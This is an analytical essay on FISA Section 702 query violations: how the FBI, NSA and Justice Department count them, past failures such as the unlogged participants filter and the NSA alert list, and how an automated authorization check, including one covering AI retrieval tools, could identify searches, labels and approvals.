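Suppose an FBI analyst runs the forty names from the trade fair as one batch job, with no facts about any of them, and repeats the job the next morning because the printout went missing. Officials could describe this as one bad decision, forty people searched or eighty improper queries. NSD would count eighty violations because it counts every query, including repeats. If one of the forty people is American, the FBI's system labels the entire batch as U.S. person queries, so the bureau's total for such queries rises by eighty. ODNI's annual figure excludes repeated terms, so it would rise by only forty.

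Removing repeated queries lowers the published totals. The FBI's U.S. person queries for 2022 numbered 204,090 with repeats and 119,383 without. For 2021 the figures were 3,394,053 and 2,964,643. None of these figures is a count of people, since one person may have a name, a passport number and several email addresses, each of which is a separate term.

Batch jobs also make violation counts a poor measure of how often employees make mistakes. They accounted for more than 99 percent of the violations that NSD reported from its follow-up to the internal audit in early 2022. A check that stopped a few large batches could therefore prevent thousands of violations while correcting only a few decisions.

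Batch jobs can also make violation rates look too low. The published share of reviewed FBI queries that broke a rule more than doubled, from 3.2 percent in the second half of 2021 to 7.5 percent in the next six months. But the reviews in the earlier period included about 1.9 million queries from the batch jobs about the Russian cyber threat, all of which NSD found proper. Without them, the 81,289 violations would be about 13 percent of some 620,000 queries, and the rate would have fallen in each of the next two periods, to 7.5 and then 4.8 percent. The 13 percent figure is also imperfect, because NSD drew many of the remaining queries from a sample of batch jobs.

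The reporting dates can also cause confusion. NSD suspended its reviews of FBI field offices from March 2020 to February 2021 because of the pandemic, which is the main reason the table shows only 207 violations for the period ending in May 2021. Many FBI employees were breaking the rules at the time, but NSD reported most of those violations later. The pandemic lowered the number of NSA targeting errors because fewer targets traveled to the United States, as ODNI pointed out, so NSA had to stop collecting less often.

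When an FBI query had both a bad reason and a wrong label, NSD generally counted it only under the query standard, so the number of mislabeled queries is too low. But many labeling violations did Americans no harm. Of the 702 labeling violations in the table for early 2022, 371 were searches that employees had labeled as American but that were for foreigners or for things like FBI case numbers. The other 331 were undermarks.

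Even the officials who compile the totals have reported them inconsistently. For the second half of 2020, one assessment listed 1,262 FBI query violations and the next two listed 910, before ODNI corrected the figure to 1,266.

### The violations as test cases

An authorization check must receive the search, identify whom it is about, assess the reason for it and find any approval the rules require. The useful way to sort query violations here is by which of these steps the software would have had to get right.

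The record contains the least evidence about approvals at the FBI, because in the years with the most violations its employees did not yet need an attorney's approval for an ordinary U.S. person query. The one narrow exception was a requirement, in force from 2018 until RISAA repealed it, that the FBI get a court order before opening the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes by Americans. Agents opened such results a few times, and the bureau never applied for an order. NSA's record is more useful here because its analysts already needed a lawyer's approval to use a U.S. person term to search the content of messages.

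| Question for the check | Violations on record | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search reach a check? | Searches that included Section 702 data by default, without the user's knowledge; use of a filter that the FBI did not record as a query until 2025 | No full count. NSD reported no accidental searches for December 2021 to May 2022, after the FBI changed the default |
| Whom did the search concern? | Americans labeled as foreign; foreigners or case numbers labeled as American | About 390 FBI queries with the first error and about 1,480 with the second, June to November 2022 |
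| Was the reason good? | No specific facts behind the search; a term broad enough to bring in unrelated messages; a purpose that the rules did not allow | 521 FBI queries, June to November 2022, of which 259 used U.S. person terms |
| Was approval in place? | NSA searches for U.S. persons without a lawyer's approval or beyond its limits; FBI crime searches without a court order | About 62 percent of NSA's query violations, December 2021 to May 2022; one FBI case, June to November 2022 |

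## Does every search pass through the check?

The seven-step check runs only when the software treats an action as a query. Otherwise, none of the steps runs, and the action is left out of the counts that auditors use. The court record contains several such failures, and in most of them the employees were not trying to get around the rules. They clicked on a filter, typed a name into a tool that searched more than they realized, or relied on software that ran searches by itself.

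### The participants filter

System 1 has an "advanced filter function" that helps FBI employees review the messages of accounts under surveillance. One part of it, the participants filter, let an agent go straight to the people in contact with a target. In the Denver example, an agent working on the foreign intelligence officer would have used it like this:

1. The agent picked the officer's case file number or email address from a drop-down menu, or found it with a search bar.
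2. System 1 listed the "participants", the people in communication with the officer's account. The drop-down version also showed how many times each of them appeared.
3. The agent clicked on the consultant's address.
4. System 1 displayed the consultant's messages.

If the agent had typed the same address into the search box, System 1 would have shown the usual prompts for a U.S. person query. The FBI had not considered clicking the address a query, so the click produced no prompt and nobody had set up System 1 to record it.

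NSD learned of the filter in about August 2024 from lawyers who do not themselves have access to System 1. It promptly told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), then watched the filter in use and consulted ODNI and the FBI's technical and legal staff. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), NSD reported in February 2025 that the filter met the definition of a query. Selecting a participant did more than sort the results of an earlier search, because it turned that person's account into a query term, which System 1 used to retrieve raw, or unminimized, information.

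System 1 had not logged each use of the filter, so by then nobody knew how often agents had used it or on whom. Without historical data, NSD could only estimate whether the searches had followed the rules. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, NSD reasoned that if the original search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered ones probably met the query standard too, because each was narrower than the search it came from.

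That argument is stronger for the design requirement, because a narrower search brings in less unrelated material. But the facts that justify searching the whole mailbox don't necessarily justify picking out one person in it. The officer's mailbox may be full of foreign intelligence while his emails to a niece in Ohio contain none, so an agent who clicked on the niece would have needed facts about her.

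Even searches that met the standard probably broke other rules. NSD thought it likely that the filter had generated U.S. person queries, which would have lacked the approval, written justification and record that the law requires. Some might have been sensitive queries or searches solely for evidence of a crime. NSD found no affirmative sign of either, but the system kept no log, so this is weak evidence that there were none. The published count of U.S. person queries for 2024 omits these searches (Brennan Center, *FISA Section 702*, 2026), and the omission affects the compliance rates that officials cite.

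The filter stayed on during the months-long assessment. NSD then directed the FBI to switch it off, and the bureau did so in early 2025. The FBI changed System 1 so that each use of the filter counts as a query, is recorded, and brings up the standard prompts. Later in 2025, NSD judged the new version consistent with the law, the FBI turned the filter back on, and NSD informed the court.

The fault needed only a small engineering fix. The agent makes the same click as before, but the software now treats it as a search. The hard part was noticing that a feature meant to make messages easier to read was also a way to search them.

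### The March 2026 ruling on filter tools

The question arose again within a year, when the FISC approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026 but objected to filter tools at several agencies. The opinion is classified, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported on it on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026). None of its text is available, so we have only accounts of it, some of which deserve more trust than others.

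The best evidence is a set of unclassified government talking points. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) quotes them as saying that the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". According to the talking points, the White House had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem. That date is thirty days after the ruling, which is the period FISA allows for correcting procedures that the court has found deficient, so the judge's objection was probably a formal finding.

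Exactly what the court found is less certain. The New York Times reported that narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search about a foreign target into a U.S. person query, and that the agencies must re-engineer their tools. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed those details. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the same newspaper and its unnamed source, reported more broadly that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA may not use filters to examine the messages of specific people in contact with foreigners. The two versions are consistent if the court barred the tools until they prompt and record as the FBI's rebuilt filter does, but that is a guess.

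The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, draws the harshest conclusion from the press reports. In its reading, the FBI kept using a similar tool after NSD shut down the participants filter, this time seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and NSA and the CIA used tools like it. If that is right, the 2026 case is worse than the earlier one, because NSD had just spent months deciding that such a feature was a query. The rebuilt participants filter requires a justification and an approval, so this objection more likely concerns a separate tool, though only the opinion can settle that.

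The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. GDELT Cloud's *DOJ appeals court ruling limiting federal use of spy tool* (2026), a database entry, dates the New York Times report of the appeal to 16 April, the filing deadline. Senator Alex Padilla also referred to an appeal in a written question to Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, according to VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting. Nothing public shows whether the appeal has ended.

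The government should have released the opinion by now. The law requires it to declassify significant FISC opinions, and the administration's own documents promise a review for release within 180 days. It met that timeline in 2025, when ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 opinion on 12 September, 178 days after the court issued it. In 2026 the deadline passed on 13 September without a release, Baratta (2026) reported later that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Asked in writing in July whether he would meet the deadline, Blanche had answered "Yes". Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave him and the Director of National Intelligence until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible.

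In October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. ODNI had not responded when EPIC sued it on 24 November in the federal district court in Washington. The opinion was still secret in early December 2026.

A government programmer with a clearance may be able to read the ruling before writing a rule for filters, but an outsider assessing the resulting check can't. Until the ruling is published, anyone designing or assessing a check is safer assuming the stricter reading, in which picking out an American's messages from a set of results counts as a search for that American.

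### Searching data without knowing it

Until 2021, many FBI employees searched Section 702 data by accident. Besides System 1, they used the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), which could search many datasets at once. Both systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user chose to leave it out. An agent investigating a bank fraud who typed a witness's name into DIVS to find an old case file would also have searched the raw communications of foreign targets. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI had chosen this default to reduce the chance of missing a threat.

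NSD found a significant number of improper searches by people who did not intend to search Section 702 data and did not know they were doing so. The option to leave the data out was therefore of little use to them.

An authorization check would have covered these searches, though not the clicks on the filter, and the bank fraud agent would have had no foreign intelligence reason to give. But the check would also have interrupted many ordinary searches to require a reason, and employees who face an irrelevant question all day learn which answer lets them continue. The FBI introduced a mild version of this check in 2019, when its systems began hiding the Section 702 results of a U.S. person query until the user entered a justification. NSD later found that several employees had used work-arounds to read the content without entering one, so in 2023 the FBI began requiring the justification before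 the search.

A change in default settings ended most of the accidental searches. At the direction of Justice Department leaders, the FBI altered DIVS in June 2021 and System 1 in August so that searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user deliberately included it. The FBI also added a reminder for users who had not opted in, since someone who needs the data can forget to include it. The FISC compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year, saw "a precipitous decline" in U.S. person queries, and found no other apparent explanation.

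The court may have given the new default a little too much credit. The FBI began requiring an attorney's approval for large batch jobs that same June, and very large cyber batch jobs had inflated the numbers for the first half of the year. But both the inspector general and the witnesses thought the default had a major effect. Apparently, a large share of the FBI's searches for Americans in this data were ones nobody would have chosen to run if asked.

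In September 2023 the FBI went further and removed FISA data from DIVS entirely. That leaves System 1 and a smaller database, System 2, in which employees run a few Section 702 searches. Checking every search requires a complete list of the systems where people can search. After RISAA, the FBI's internal auditors set out to review every U.S. person query, but they did not obtain System 2's logs until March 2025, almost a year later.

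NSA had run into both problems years earlier, and Judge Rosemary Collyer described them in a FISC opinion of 26 April 2017. They involved "upstream" data, which NSA collects from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic rather than from email companies. Upstream collection could pick up bundles of messages in which only one involved a target, and some of the others might be entirely between Americans. From 2011, NSA's rules therefore banned searches of upstream internet data using terms that identified Americans. In October 2016, the government told the court that analysts had been breaking the ban far more often than it had disclosed.

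NSA attributed most of this to human error. But some of its tools searched several datasets at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out, and Collyer observed that an opt-in would have done more for compliance. The FBI switched to an opt-in four years later. For one tool, NSA reviewed six months of searches about Americans who were under separate court-approved surveillance and estimated that about 85 percent had broken the rules. Some analysts had not realized they needed to exclude certain datasets, and others had not known how.

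NSA's own reviews had left out tools that did not report to its query audit system. In January 2017 the agency was still trying to identify every system that stored upstream data and every tool that could search it. Without a complete list, it could not have put a check on every search. NSA eventually stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, the most troublesome part of upstream collection, and agreed to delete most of what it had already gathered that way. The court then let analysts search the newer, narrower data under the same rules as other Section 702 data.

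### Searches that run by themselves

The closest historical match to an automated authorization check comes from another NSA program. In 2006 the FISC began to let NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which showed who called whom and when but not what they said. NSA could search the records only with a number that it had reasonable grounds to connect to certain terrorist groups and that designated officials had approved.

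NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its analysts. Software compared each day's incoming call records with the list and raised an alert when it found a match. According to Judge Reggie Walton's order of 2 March 2009, which the government declassified in 2013, the list held 17,835 numbers in mid-January 2009, and officials had approved only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent. The comparison had run since the program began, while NSA told the court in its reports that the list contained only approved numbers.

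NSA explained that its staff had thought the rule applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in the main database. They believed that checking records as they arrived did not need approval. Walton rejected this because NSA itself decided when and where to archive the records, so its reading would have made the court's rule "merely optional". The argument resembles the FBI's original view of the participants filter. In both cases, people accepted the rule about searching but did not count one way of finding information as a search.

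Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts also searched the restricted call records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, unaware that their tool reached those records. NSA responded by adding an opt-in to a new version of the tool, which made analysts enable access to the records and acknowledge that they were doing so. One analyst who had not installed the new version searched with five more unapproved numbers. Between December 2008 and January 2009, two analysts who believed they were searching other data used 280 more. An opt-in in the user's own software works only if users have the right version and understand what they are agreeing to.

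In February 2009 NSA installed a stronger control, which blocked any search of the call records on a number that was not on the approved list, whether a person or an automated process ran the search. It checked only whether the number was on the list, which is about as simple and reliable as an authorization check can be. This one block dealt with the alert list, the old tools and the confused analysts.

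The block could not prevent every violation. About 3,000 American phone numbers had been marked as approved without the review by NSA's lawyers that the court required. NSA withdrew those approvals shortly before it installed the block, which would otherwise have accepted all the numbers because they were listed as approved. The block also did not control what happened to search results. In June 2009 the court learned that NSA had been putting unminimized results into a database that staff at the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could open.

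NSA also had trouble finding everything that accessed the records. While investigating the alert list, it discovered that another tool, which told analysts how active a phone number was, had been searching the call records since 2006 for numbers that nobody had approved. The agency's director acknowledged that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. In addition to the new block, Walton required NSA to get the court's approval for each number from March until September 2009, except in emergencies.

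Automated searches have continued to cause problems in the Section 702 program, on a smaller scale. The court's March 2025 opinion describes standing alerts in an FBI system that attached markings to stored messages. One alert, meant to mark empty items to help manage the workflow, sometimes marked items that were not empty, such as emails with information only in the header. The court thought that running such alerts might involve queries. The markings also interfered with deletion. The FBI must delete unreviewed raw data after about five years, but its deletion software could treat any marking as a sign that someone had reviewed the item. The FBI switched the alert off in October 2024 but can't tell which markings came from alerts, so it doesn't know how much data it kept too long. The court judged the effect on privacy to be small.

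The same opinion describes an NSA system that let analysts search Section 702 data with identifiers NSA had chosen for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much American spying abroad, without confirming that the searches met the Section 702 query standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. When the court asked whether NSA could suspend these searches, the government replied that doing so would "significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence reporting. In December 2024 the government concluded that the searches were lawful after all, because executive branch policies kept NSA's choice of targets within FISA's definition in practice.

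The court did not think the evidence fully supported that. It ordered the government to explain how those policies satisfied all three parts of the standard, and whether Americans' identifiers could end up among the search terms. An automated check that looks up approvals could easily repeat this mistake, because the lookup can succeed even when someone approved the term for another purpose, under another definition.

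### AI retrieval and the legal meaning of "query"

The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications and does not mention AI. Whether an AI tool runs queries therefore depends on that wording and on the cases about filters and alerts.

When an AI agent writes its own searches, each search is clearly a query, because the agent produces names and numbers and uses them to retrieve messages. This is true even if the employee asked only one question in a chat window. The risk is in the logging. If the agent ran thirty searches to answer that question, a system that recorded only what the employee typed would show one query instead of thirty.

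Similarity search probably uses "terms" too, though this is less obvious. The software converts every stored message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, then returns the messages whose numbers are closest, perhaps the nearest twenty. A lawyer could argue that this uses no terms, because the software compares numbers instead of words and can return a message that shares no words with the question. That argument is weak, because the user still supplied words to get messages, and ordinary search engines also convert words into something else before matching them. NSD's treatment of the participants filter weakens it further, because NSD counted an account as a query term although the agent had only clicked on it. By the same logic, an agent who opens the consultant's email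 and presses a "find similar" button has used that email as the term.

The query standard is the harder problem. A search for a name that appears nowhere in the data returns nothing, and witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that many FBI searches end that way. A search for the twenty closest messages always returns twenty, however poor the match, so every such search exposes somebody's correspondence. A minimum closeness score would help, but someone would have to choose it, because the standard requires a search to avoid unrelated information without specifying a score.

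Whether an AI summary resembles a new search depends largely on what the employee asks. Suppose an agent has lawfully retrieved a month of the officer's messages. Asking a model to summarize them is like reading them, or like sorting earlier results, which NSD distinguished from using the participants filter. But if the agent then asks, "What has the consultant promised him?", the model goes through the messages already on screen and reports on one American, which gives the agent the same outcome as clicking the participants filter.

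Whether the question is a query depends on which feature of the filter mattered. The reasoning published in 2025 focuses on the filter's use of a participant's account to retrieve raw information again. The model in this example retrieves nothing new, so under that reasoning the question might not be a query. If the New York Times described the 2026 ruling correctly, the question would be a query, because what counts is narrowing the results to an American's messages. The classified opinion could therefore determine how AI tools like this one are allowed to work.

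Under the broader reading, an agent may read the officer's entire mailbox after one proper search, but needs an attorney's approval to look only at the part that involves the consultant. Such a rule could encourage agents to read more strangers' messages. The usual reply would be that an agent who has to read 12,000 messages won't go looking for a particular American without a good reason, whereas a filter finds that person's messages in a second. But an AI system can read 12,000 messages as easily as it can apply the filter, so the effort of reading no longer protects anyone. This seems a good reason to prefer the broader reading when a model reads the messages, even if the narrower one is tolerable when people do.

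A standing digest is the hardest case. An analyst might ask a model to go through all new messages every night and report whatever seems important, without naming a person, number or subject. Read literally, the definition would cover looking up a single phone number but not a system that reads everybody's messages. Walton's order helps somewhat, because he refused to exempt the automatic comparison of incoming records from the rule. But the alert list consisted of phone numbers, which are plainly terms, and a digest may have no terms beyond the model's general instructions. Congress could close this gap, and so could the agencies' own querying procedures if they defined a query to include any automated selection of raw messages for a person to read.

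Designers can act before the lawyers settle all of this. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Applied to Section 702, it would move the check from the search box to the point where messages leave storage. Any program requesting a raw message would have to cite a query that had passed the check, and would get only messages within that query's results. A new filter that cited no query would fail, and its developers would find out on the first day.

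This would require exemptions for software that builds indexes, makes backups or deletes old data, because that software has to read everything. Each exemption is a possible way around the check, and the FBI's alert for empty items would very likely have received one. The FBI also monitors its employees' computer activity, and it told the court that the resulting records probably contain at least some raw FISA data. A check on System 1's storage would not cover searches of those records, or questions put to an AI model trained on the messages.

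The check should also record more than the law clearly requires. If an agent asks a model about a named person within existing results, the system can log the name, the agent and the time, even while lawyers disagree about whether the question was a query. An unnecessary log takes up some storage. The participants filter had no log, and NSD could not create one afterwards.

An auditor can test this without knowing the software well. In a practice copy of the database, the auditor plants a message from an invented American, then tries to reach it through every menu, filter, alert, export and AI assistant that employees have, checking the query log after each attempt. If the message appears on the screen with no entry in the log, that route skips the check. In the live system, the auditor can compare the number of raw messages retrieved from storage with the number that logged queries account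 for. A persistent gap means that something is searching, or at least reading, messages without going through the check.

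## Does the check know whom the search is about?

A search that reaches the check can still skip most of it, because the user labels the subject of the search. If the user picks "neither" instead of "U.S. person" or "presumed U.S. person", the search needs no written statement of facts or attorney's approval, and an audit is not guaranteed.

In 2018 Congress told the agencies to keep a record of each U.S. person query term. The FBI proposed to log all its queries without marking which ones concerned Americans. The court that hears appeals from the FISC ruled against the bureau in 2019, in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. That year the FBI's systems began prompting users to mark whether a query concerned an American.

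### Who counts as a U.S. person

Under the FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024), the U.S. person that a term is "reasonably likely" to identify doesn't have to be human. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that many of these terms belong to companies or associations, and that some refer to infrastructure inside the United States. In ODNI's *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702*, officials credit searches for such infrastructure with helping to prevent cyberattacks. A product name usually isn't a U.S. person term, so an agent may search for "Boeing 737" without treating it as one. But "Ford Crown Victoria" with a license plate number is a U.S. person term if the car's owner is American.

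For people whose status the FBI doesn't know, the procedures set these presumptions:

- The FBI presumes that someone known to be in the United States is a U.S. person, unless it has identified that person as a foreigner without permanent residence or has other good reason to think so.
- It presumes that someone known to be abroad, or whose location it does not know, is foreign, unless it has good reason to think otherwise.
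- It presumes that anyone who was ever a citizen or permanent resident still is one. To drop this presumption, an employee must consult the bureau's lawyers, and for a former citizen NSD as well.
- It presumes that an unincorporated association based abroad is foreign, unless a substantial number of its members are probably Americans.

The 2025 procedures are identical to ones the court had already approved, according to the FISC's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), so these presumptions carried over.

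The second presumption, that a user whose location is unknown is foreign, matters most for a check. A webmail address with no known owner has no known location either, so the rules treat it as foreign. If it belongs to an American teacher living in Vienna, that label is legally correct, though mistaken, until someone at the FBI has reason to think she is American. Software that followed the procedures perfectly would therefore still apply the lighter requirements to searches for some Americans' names and addresses, and no auditor would record a violation.

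### How often the labels were wrong

In 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 FBI queries that broke the labeling rules. Over 90 percent were undermarks, meaning searches about Americans that were labeled as foreign. Many came from large batch jobs. In 2022 and 2023, most of the labeling errors NSD found were searches about foreigners that were labeled as American.

NSD can find U.S.-person queries mislabeled as foreign only by reviewing queries labeled as foreign, and it reviews a sample of them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports the results of two sets of reviews of queries that users had labeled as not concerning a U.S. person.

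| Review | Queries read | Broke a rule | U.S. person queries with the wrong label | Spam searches | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample across the FBI, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 field offices and one headquarters division, to January 2025 | 10,667 | 149 | 64 | 43 | 42 |

The 66 undermarks make up only 0.6 percent of the queries in the two rows, and a single user who relied on outdated guidance produced 37 of the 66. An automated check could have applied the current guidance to that user's searches on the day the guidance changed. But a check that someone forgot to update would apply the outdated guidance to every user in the bureau.

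The rate still represents a large number of searches. NSD examined between 60 and 90 days of searches in each office. Even if every period was 90 days, 64 undermarks would come to about 260 a year in those 19 units, or about 110 without the user who had the old guidance. The 98.6 percent compliance rate that officials cite for searches about Americans excludes these undermarks because it covers only searches that the FBI had labeled correctly or too cautiously.

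Most of the mislabeled searches seem to have been honest mistakes, but a false label can also be used to avoid the rules deliberately. Under the bureau's disciplinary procedures, the FBI found one employee negligent for labeling an American as foreign in order to read the results without writing a justification. The search itself met the query standard.

### What software can tell from the term

Some search terms are nearly enough on their own to show whether a label is right. The United States issues passports almost entirely to its citizens, so a U.S. passport number that a user has labeled as foreign is almost certainly an undermark. But the software first has to recognize the term as a U.S. passport number, and many of these have nine digits, as do British passport numbers and American Social Security numbers. A check should therefore ask the user what kind of identifier the term is,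 and from which country, before testing the label.

A phone number is weaker evidence that a search is about a U.S. person. Canada and much of the Caribbean share the +1 prefix with the United States, so the software needs a table of area codes to tell them apart. Even a Denver number may belong to someone in Lagos, because internet phone services give American numbers to customers abroad. An internet address in Virginia may belong to an American company or to a server rented by a foreign hacker. A Social Security number shows that someone has dealt with the American government, but foreign students and workers on temporary visas can have one. The check should refer searches that use any of these identifiers to a person, though some of the referrals will be wrong.

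The search term can also make an American look foreign. The American teacher in Vienna may have an email address with an Austrian provider, ending in ".at". A pattern test, such as the one in the FBI's Query Assistant, would not flag it. If the bureau knows that she is American, that information is in a case file, an interview note or a visa record, which the user may or may not have read.

The check could get some of this information from records that the FBI already keeps. The bureau's procedures require it to keep a record of each U.S. person query term for at least five years. If one agent searched for the teacher's address in March and labeled it as American, the check could stop a second agent who labels it as foreign in June. This comparison is easy to run and doesn't require guessing anyone's nationality, but it works only for people whom somebody has already searched for and labeled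 correctly.

Approval forms are another useful record, and the check should search them for each term, whatever label the user chose. For 7 of the 64 undermarks in the office reviews, the users had obtained an attorney's approval for a U.S. person query and then accidentally picked the wrong label. In a separate review, NSD found 30 more undermarks by two users who were searching for material that prosecutors had to disclose, and an attorney had approved all of those as well. A check that looked for an approval form only after the user chose the U.S. person label would miss all 37. Searching the forms would not catch the other 57 undermarks in the office reviews, because those users had no approval.

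### One name and five people

Names are harder because many people can share one. Suppose the foreign intelligence officer from the Denver example writes that "Daniel Novak" will bring samples to Vienna on the morning train from Brno, in the Czech Republic. An agent wants to search for the name, but the FBI's other records contain five men called Daniel Novak.

| Daniel Novak | What the FBI knows | Label under the rules |
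|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Brno | Czech citizen, no known stay in the United States | Foreign |
| Dentist in Omaha | American citizen | U.S. person |
| Student in Boston | German, on a student visa | Foreign |
| Chemist in Prague | Had permanent residence in the 1990s, no record that he gave it up | Presumed U.S. person |
| Man in Toronto | Nothing about his citizenship | Presumed foreign |

A check based only on location would misclassify two of the five. The student lives in Boston but counts as foreign, and the chemist lives in Prague but counts as American.

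Software that has only the name might treat the five as equally likely and put the chance that the search is about an American at 40 percent. Suppose the agent, who knows about the train from Brno, puts the engineer at 90 percent, the chemist at 6 and the other three together at 4. Those figures make a foreign label reasonable. Then a second email mentions Novak's years in a Texas laboratory. If the chemist is fifty times as likely as the engineer to have worked there, odds of 90 to 6 in the engineer's favor become 300 to 90 in the chemist's favor. The agent now has to use the "presumed U.S. person" label and get an attorney's approval for the same two-word search.

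To follow this, the check would need the emails as well as the search term. A language model could read them and propose a label with reasons. But under the procedures, the decision may require "a case-by-case assessment by a trained intelligence professional", so the model's proposal probably can't replace the employee's judgment unless the rules change. The procedures also don't specify how probable "reasonably likely" is.

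A model that judged nationality from names would be worse than no model. It would tend to label an American called Nguyen or Haddad as foreign and an American called Miller as American, removing the protection from citizens with immigrant families. The official presumptions are based on people's location and status, and a check should use only that kind of evidence.

The agent has no interest in the dentist in Omaha, but a search for "Daniel Novak" would also return any message in the data that mentions him. If the check counts everyone the name could match, almost any common name becomes a U.S. person term. If it counts only the man the agent means, the search can return those messages without an attorney's approval.

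The best response is to ask the agent for another detail. The procedures treat several pieces of information used together as one term, so the agent could search for the name with the engineer's employer, or use the engineer's email address instead. This makes the label easier to get right. It also retrieves fewer strangers' messages, which the query standard requires anyway.

Comparing a name with the FBI's other files would not be a query under the Section 702 procedures, because it retrieves no Section 702 data, but it would pull up records on four men who have nothing to do with the case. The software could limit this intrusion by showing the agent only that two of the five matches are probably U.S. persons.

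### Typing errors

A mistyped term also leads to the wrong person. Of the 68 U.S. person queries that failed the query standard in the year after RISAA, 37 failed only because of a typing error. If an agent has good reason to search for j.keller but types j.kelley, the query doesn't meet the standard, and NSD reports it to the FISC as a violation even though the error was unintentional.

The same mistake can also make the label wrong. If an agent means to search for Keller, an Austrian, but types Kelley, who lives in Ohio, the agent has searched for an American under a foreign label, without approval. The search will usually return nothing, because the data contains few people's messages. The rule is still useful, because an agent who does get results may not notice at first that they belong to the wrong person.

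When an approval form exists, software can compare the search term's spelling with the form's, as the second section described. Searches labeled as foreign have no form, but software could look for the term in the open case file instead. If the term is missing but a nearly identical one is there, the software could ask the user which one is right. Software can check some identifiers without the file. The last digit of a mobile phone's 15-digit serial number is calculated from the first 14, so software can always detect a single wrong digit. Ordinary phone numbers have no such digit, and changing one digit usually produces another plausible number.

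Names also cause false alarms. Novak, Nowak and Novák may be three people or three spellings of one person's name, and an agent may try all of them on purpose. In one recorded case, a user had approval for a term but also ran a variation that NSD judged too broad. The check can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate variant, but it can treat each spelling as a new term that needs its own supporting facts.

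The Query Assistant's developers were working on a way to recognize typing errors. FBI lawyers already recommend a finding of no negligence, without a long investigation, for users with three or fewer queries that broke the rules because of typing errors.

### Sensitive subjects

The user also decides whether a term is sensitive, by choosing from a drop-down menu. NSD found seven queries that needed the Deputy Director's approval and didn't get it, although the user had filled in the approval form correctly, describing the queries as concerning both U.S. persons and the news media. An FBI attorney approved the form without a reminder that the Deputy Director had to approve it too. The user then ran the searches without marking them as sensitive in System 1.

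Software could have prevented this without any knowledge of journalism, either by copying the category from the form into the search or by detecting that the two differed. The attorney had the same information and missed the difference, which is a good argument for automating this comparison.

The comparison does not help when the user does not recognize the subject as sensitive. Two of the 64 undermarks in the office reviews also needed a higher approval, which the users had not obtained. In 2022 and 2023, NSD found that approvals were missing most often because users had misunderstood which searches the policy covered. The FBI referred one employee to its Inspection Division to find out whether a series of searches about members of media organizations, all marked as not sensitive, had been deliberate. As of the inspector general's review, this was the only referral under the disciplinary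 procedures that the FBI adopted in 2023.

A check can compare names with a list of members of Congress or registered candidates, if it can tell a senator from other people with the same name. It has no such list for the press. A newspaper's staff reporter clearly belongs to a media organization, but it is arguable whether a freelancer or the author of a popular newsletter does. FBI policy also requires an attorney's approval for any other matter "of a sensitive nature" that headquarters or the Justice Department should know about. No list could define that category, so the check has to leave it to the user or to a model that refers doubtful cases.

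### The cost of caution

The opposite error is the overmark, in which a user labels a foreigner as American. NSD counted about 301 overmarks in reports from June 2024 to May 2025. FBI staff made 113 of these deliberately while updating and testing systems. NSD gives the FISC a total each quarter but doesn't report overmarks as compliance incidents, since they don't reduce anyone's protection.

An employee who is unsure and worried about discipline therefore has a reason to choose the American label, which may partly explain why overmarks outnumbered undermarks after 2021. Each overmark creates extra paperwork and inflates the count of U.S. person queries, which Congress and the public use to judge how often the FBI searches for Americans.

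An overcautious programmer could build the same bias into software by treating every unknown person as American. The 19 units in the office reviews ran at least 10,667 queries labeled foreign in 90 days or less, a pace of more than 43,000 a year. If the check relabeled a tenth of those as U.S. person queries, attorneys would have over 4,000 more forms to read a year. NSD reviewed 9,089 U.S. person queries for the whole bureau in the year after RISAA, so these 19 units alone would increase that number by almost half.

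The FBI could avoid much of that burden by adding a fourth label for unknown people. The label "neither" now covers both a known foreign spy and the owner of a webmail address about whom the bureau knows nothing. For the new label, the FBI could require users to write one sentence on why they think the person is foreign, without needing an attorney's approval. NSD could then draw more of its samples from searches with that label, where mislabeled Americans are most likely to be.

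## Is the stated reason true and sufficient?

Even when an agent labels a search correctly, the stated reason can be false, or true but not enough to meet the query standard. In most of the large violations on record, the reason was true. The donors had given money to the campaign, and the police had arrested the protesters, but the FBI had no fact connecting each of those people to a foreign power.

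The record contains few cases of false reasons, but there may be more. An auditor can recognize a weak reason by reading it but needs another source to expose a false one.

### Who the FBI searched for

In many of the improper searches, an employee was vetting a list of people by checking whether the database held anything damaging about them. Over four days in March 2017, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people who had access to its buildings and computer systems. Its own lawyers had advised against this, according to Just Security's *The FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, which analyzes an October 2018 FISC opinion. The aim was presumably to find insiders with foreign ties, but working at the FBI is not evidence of such ties.

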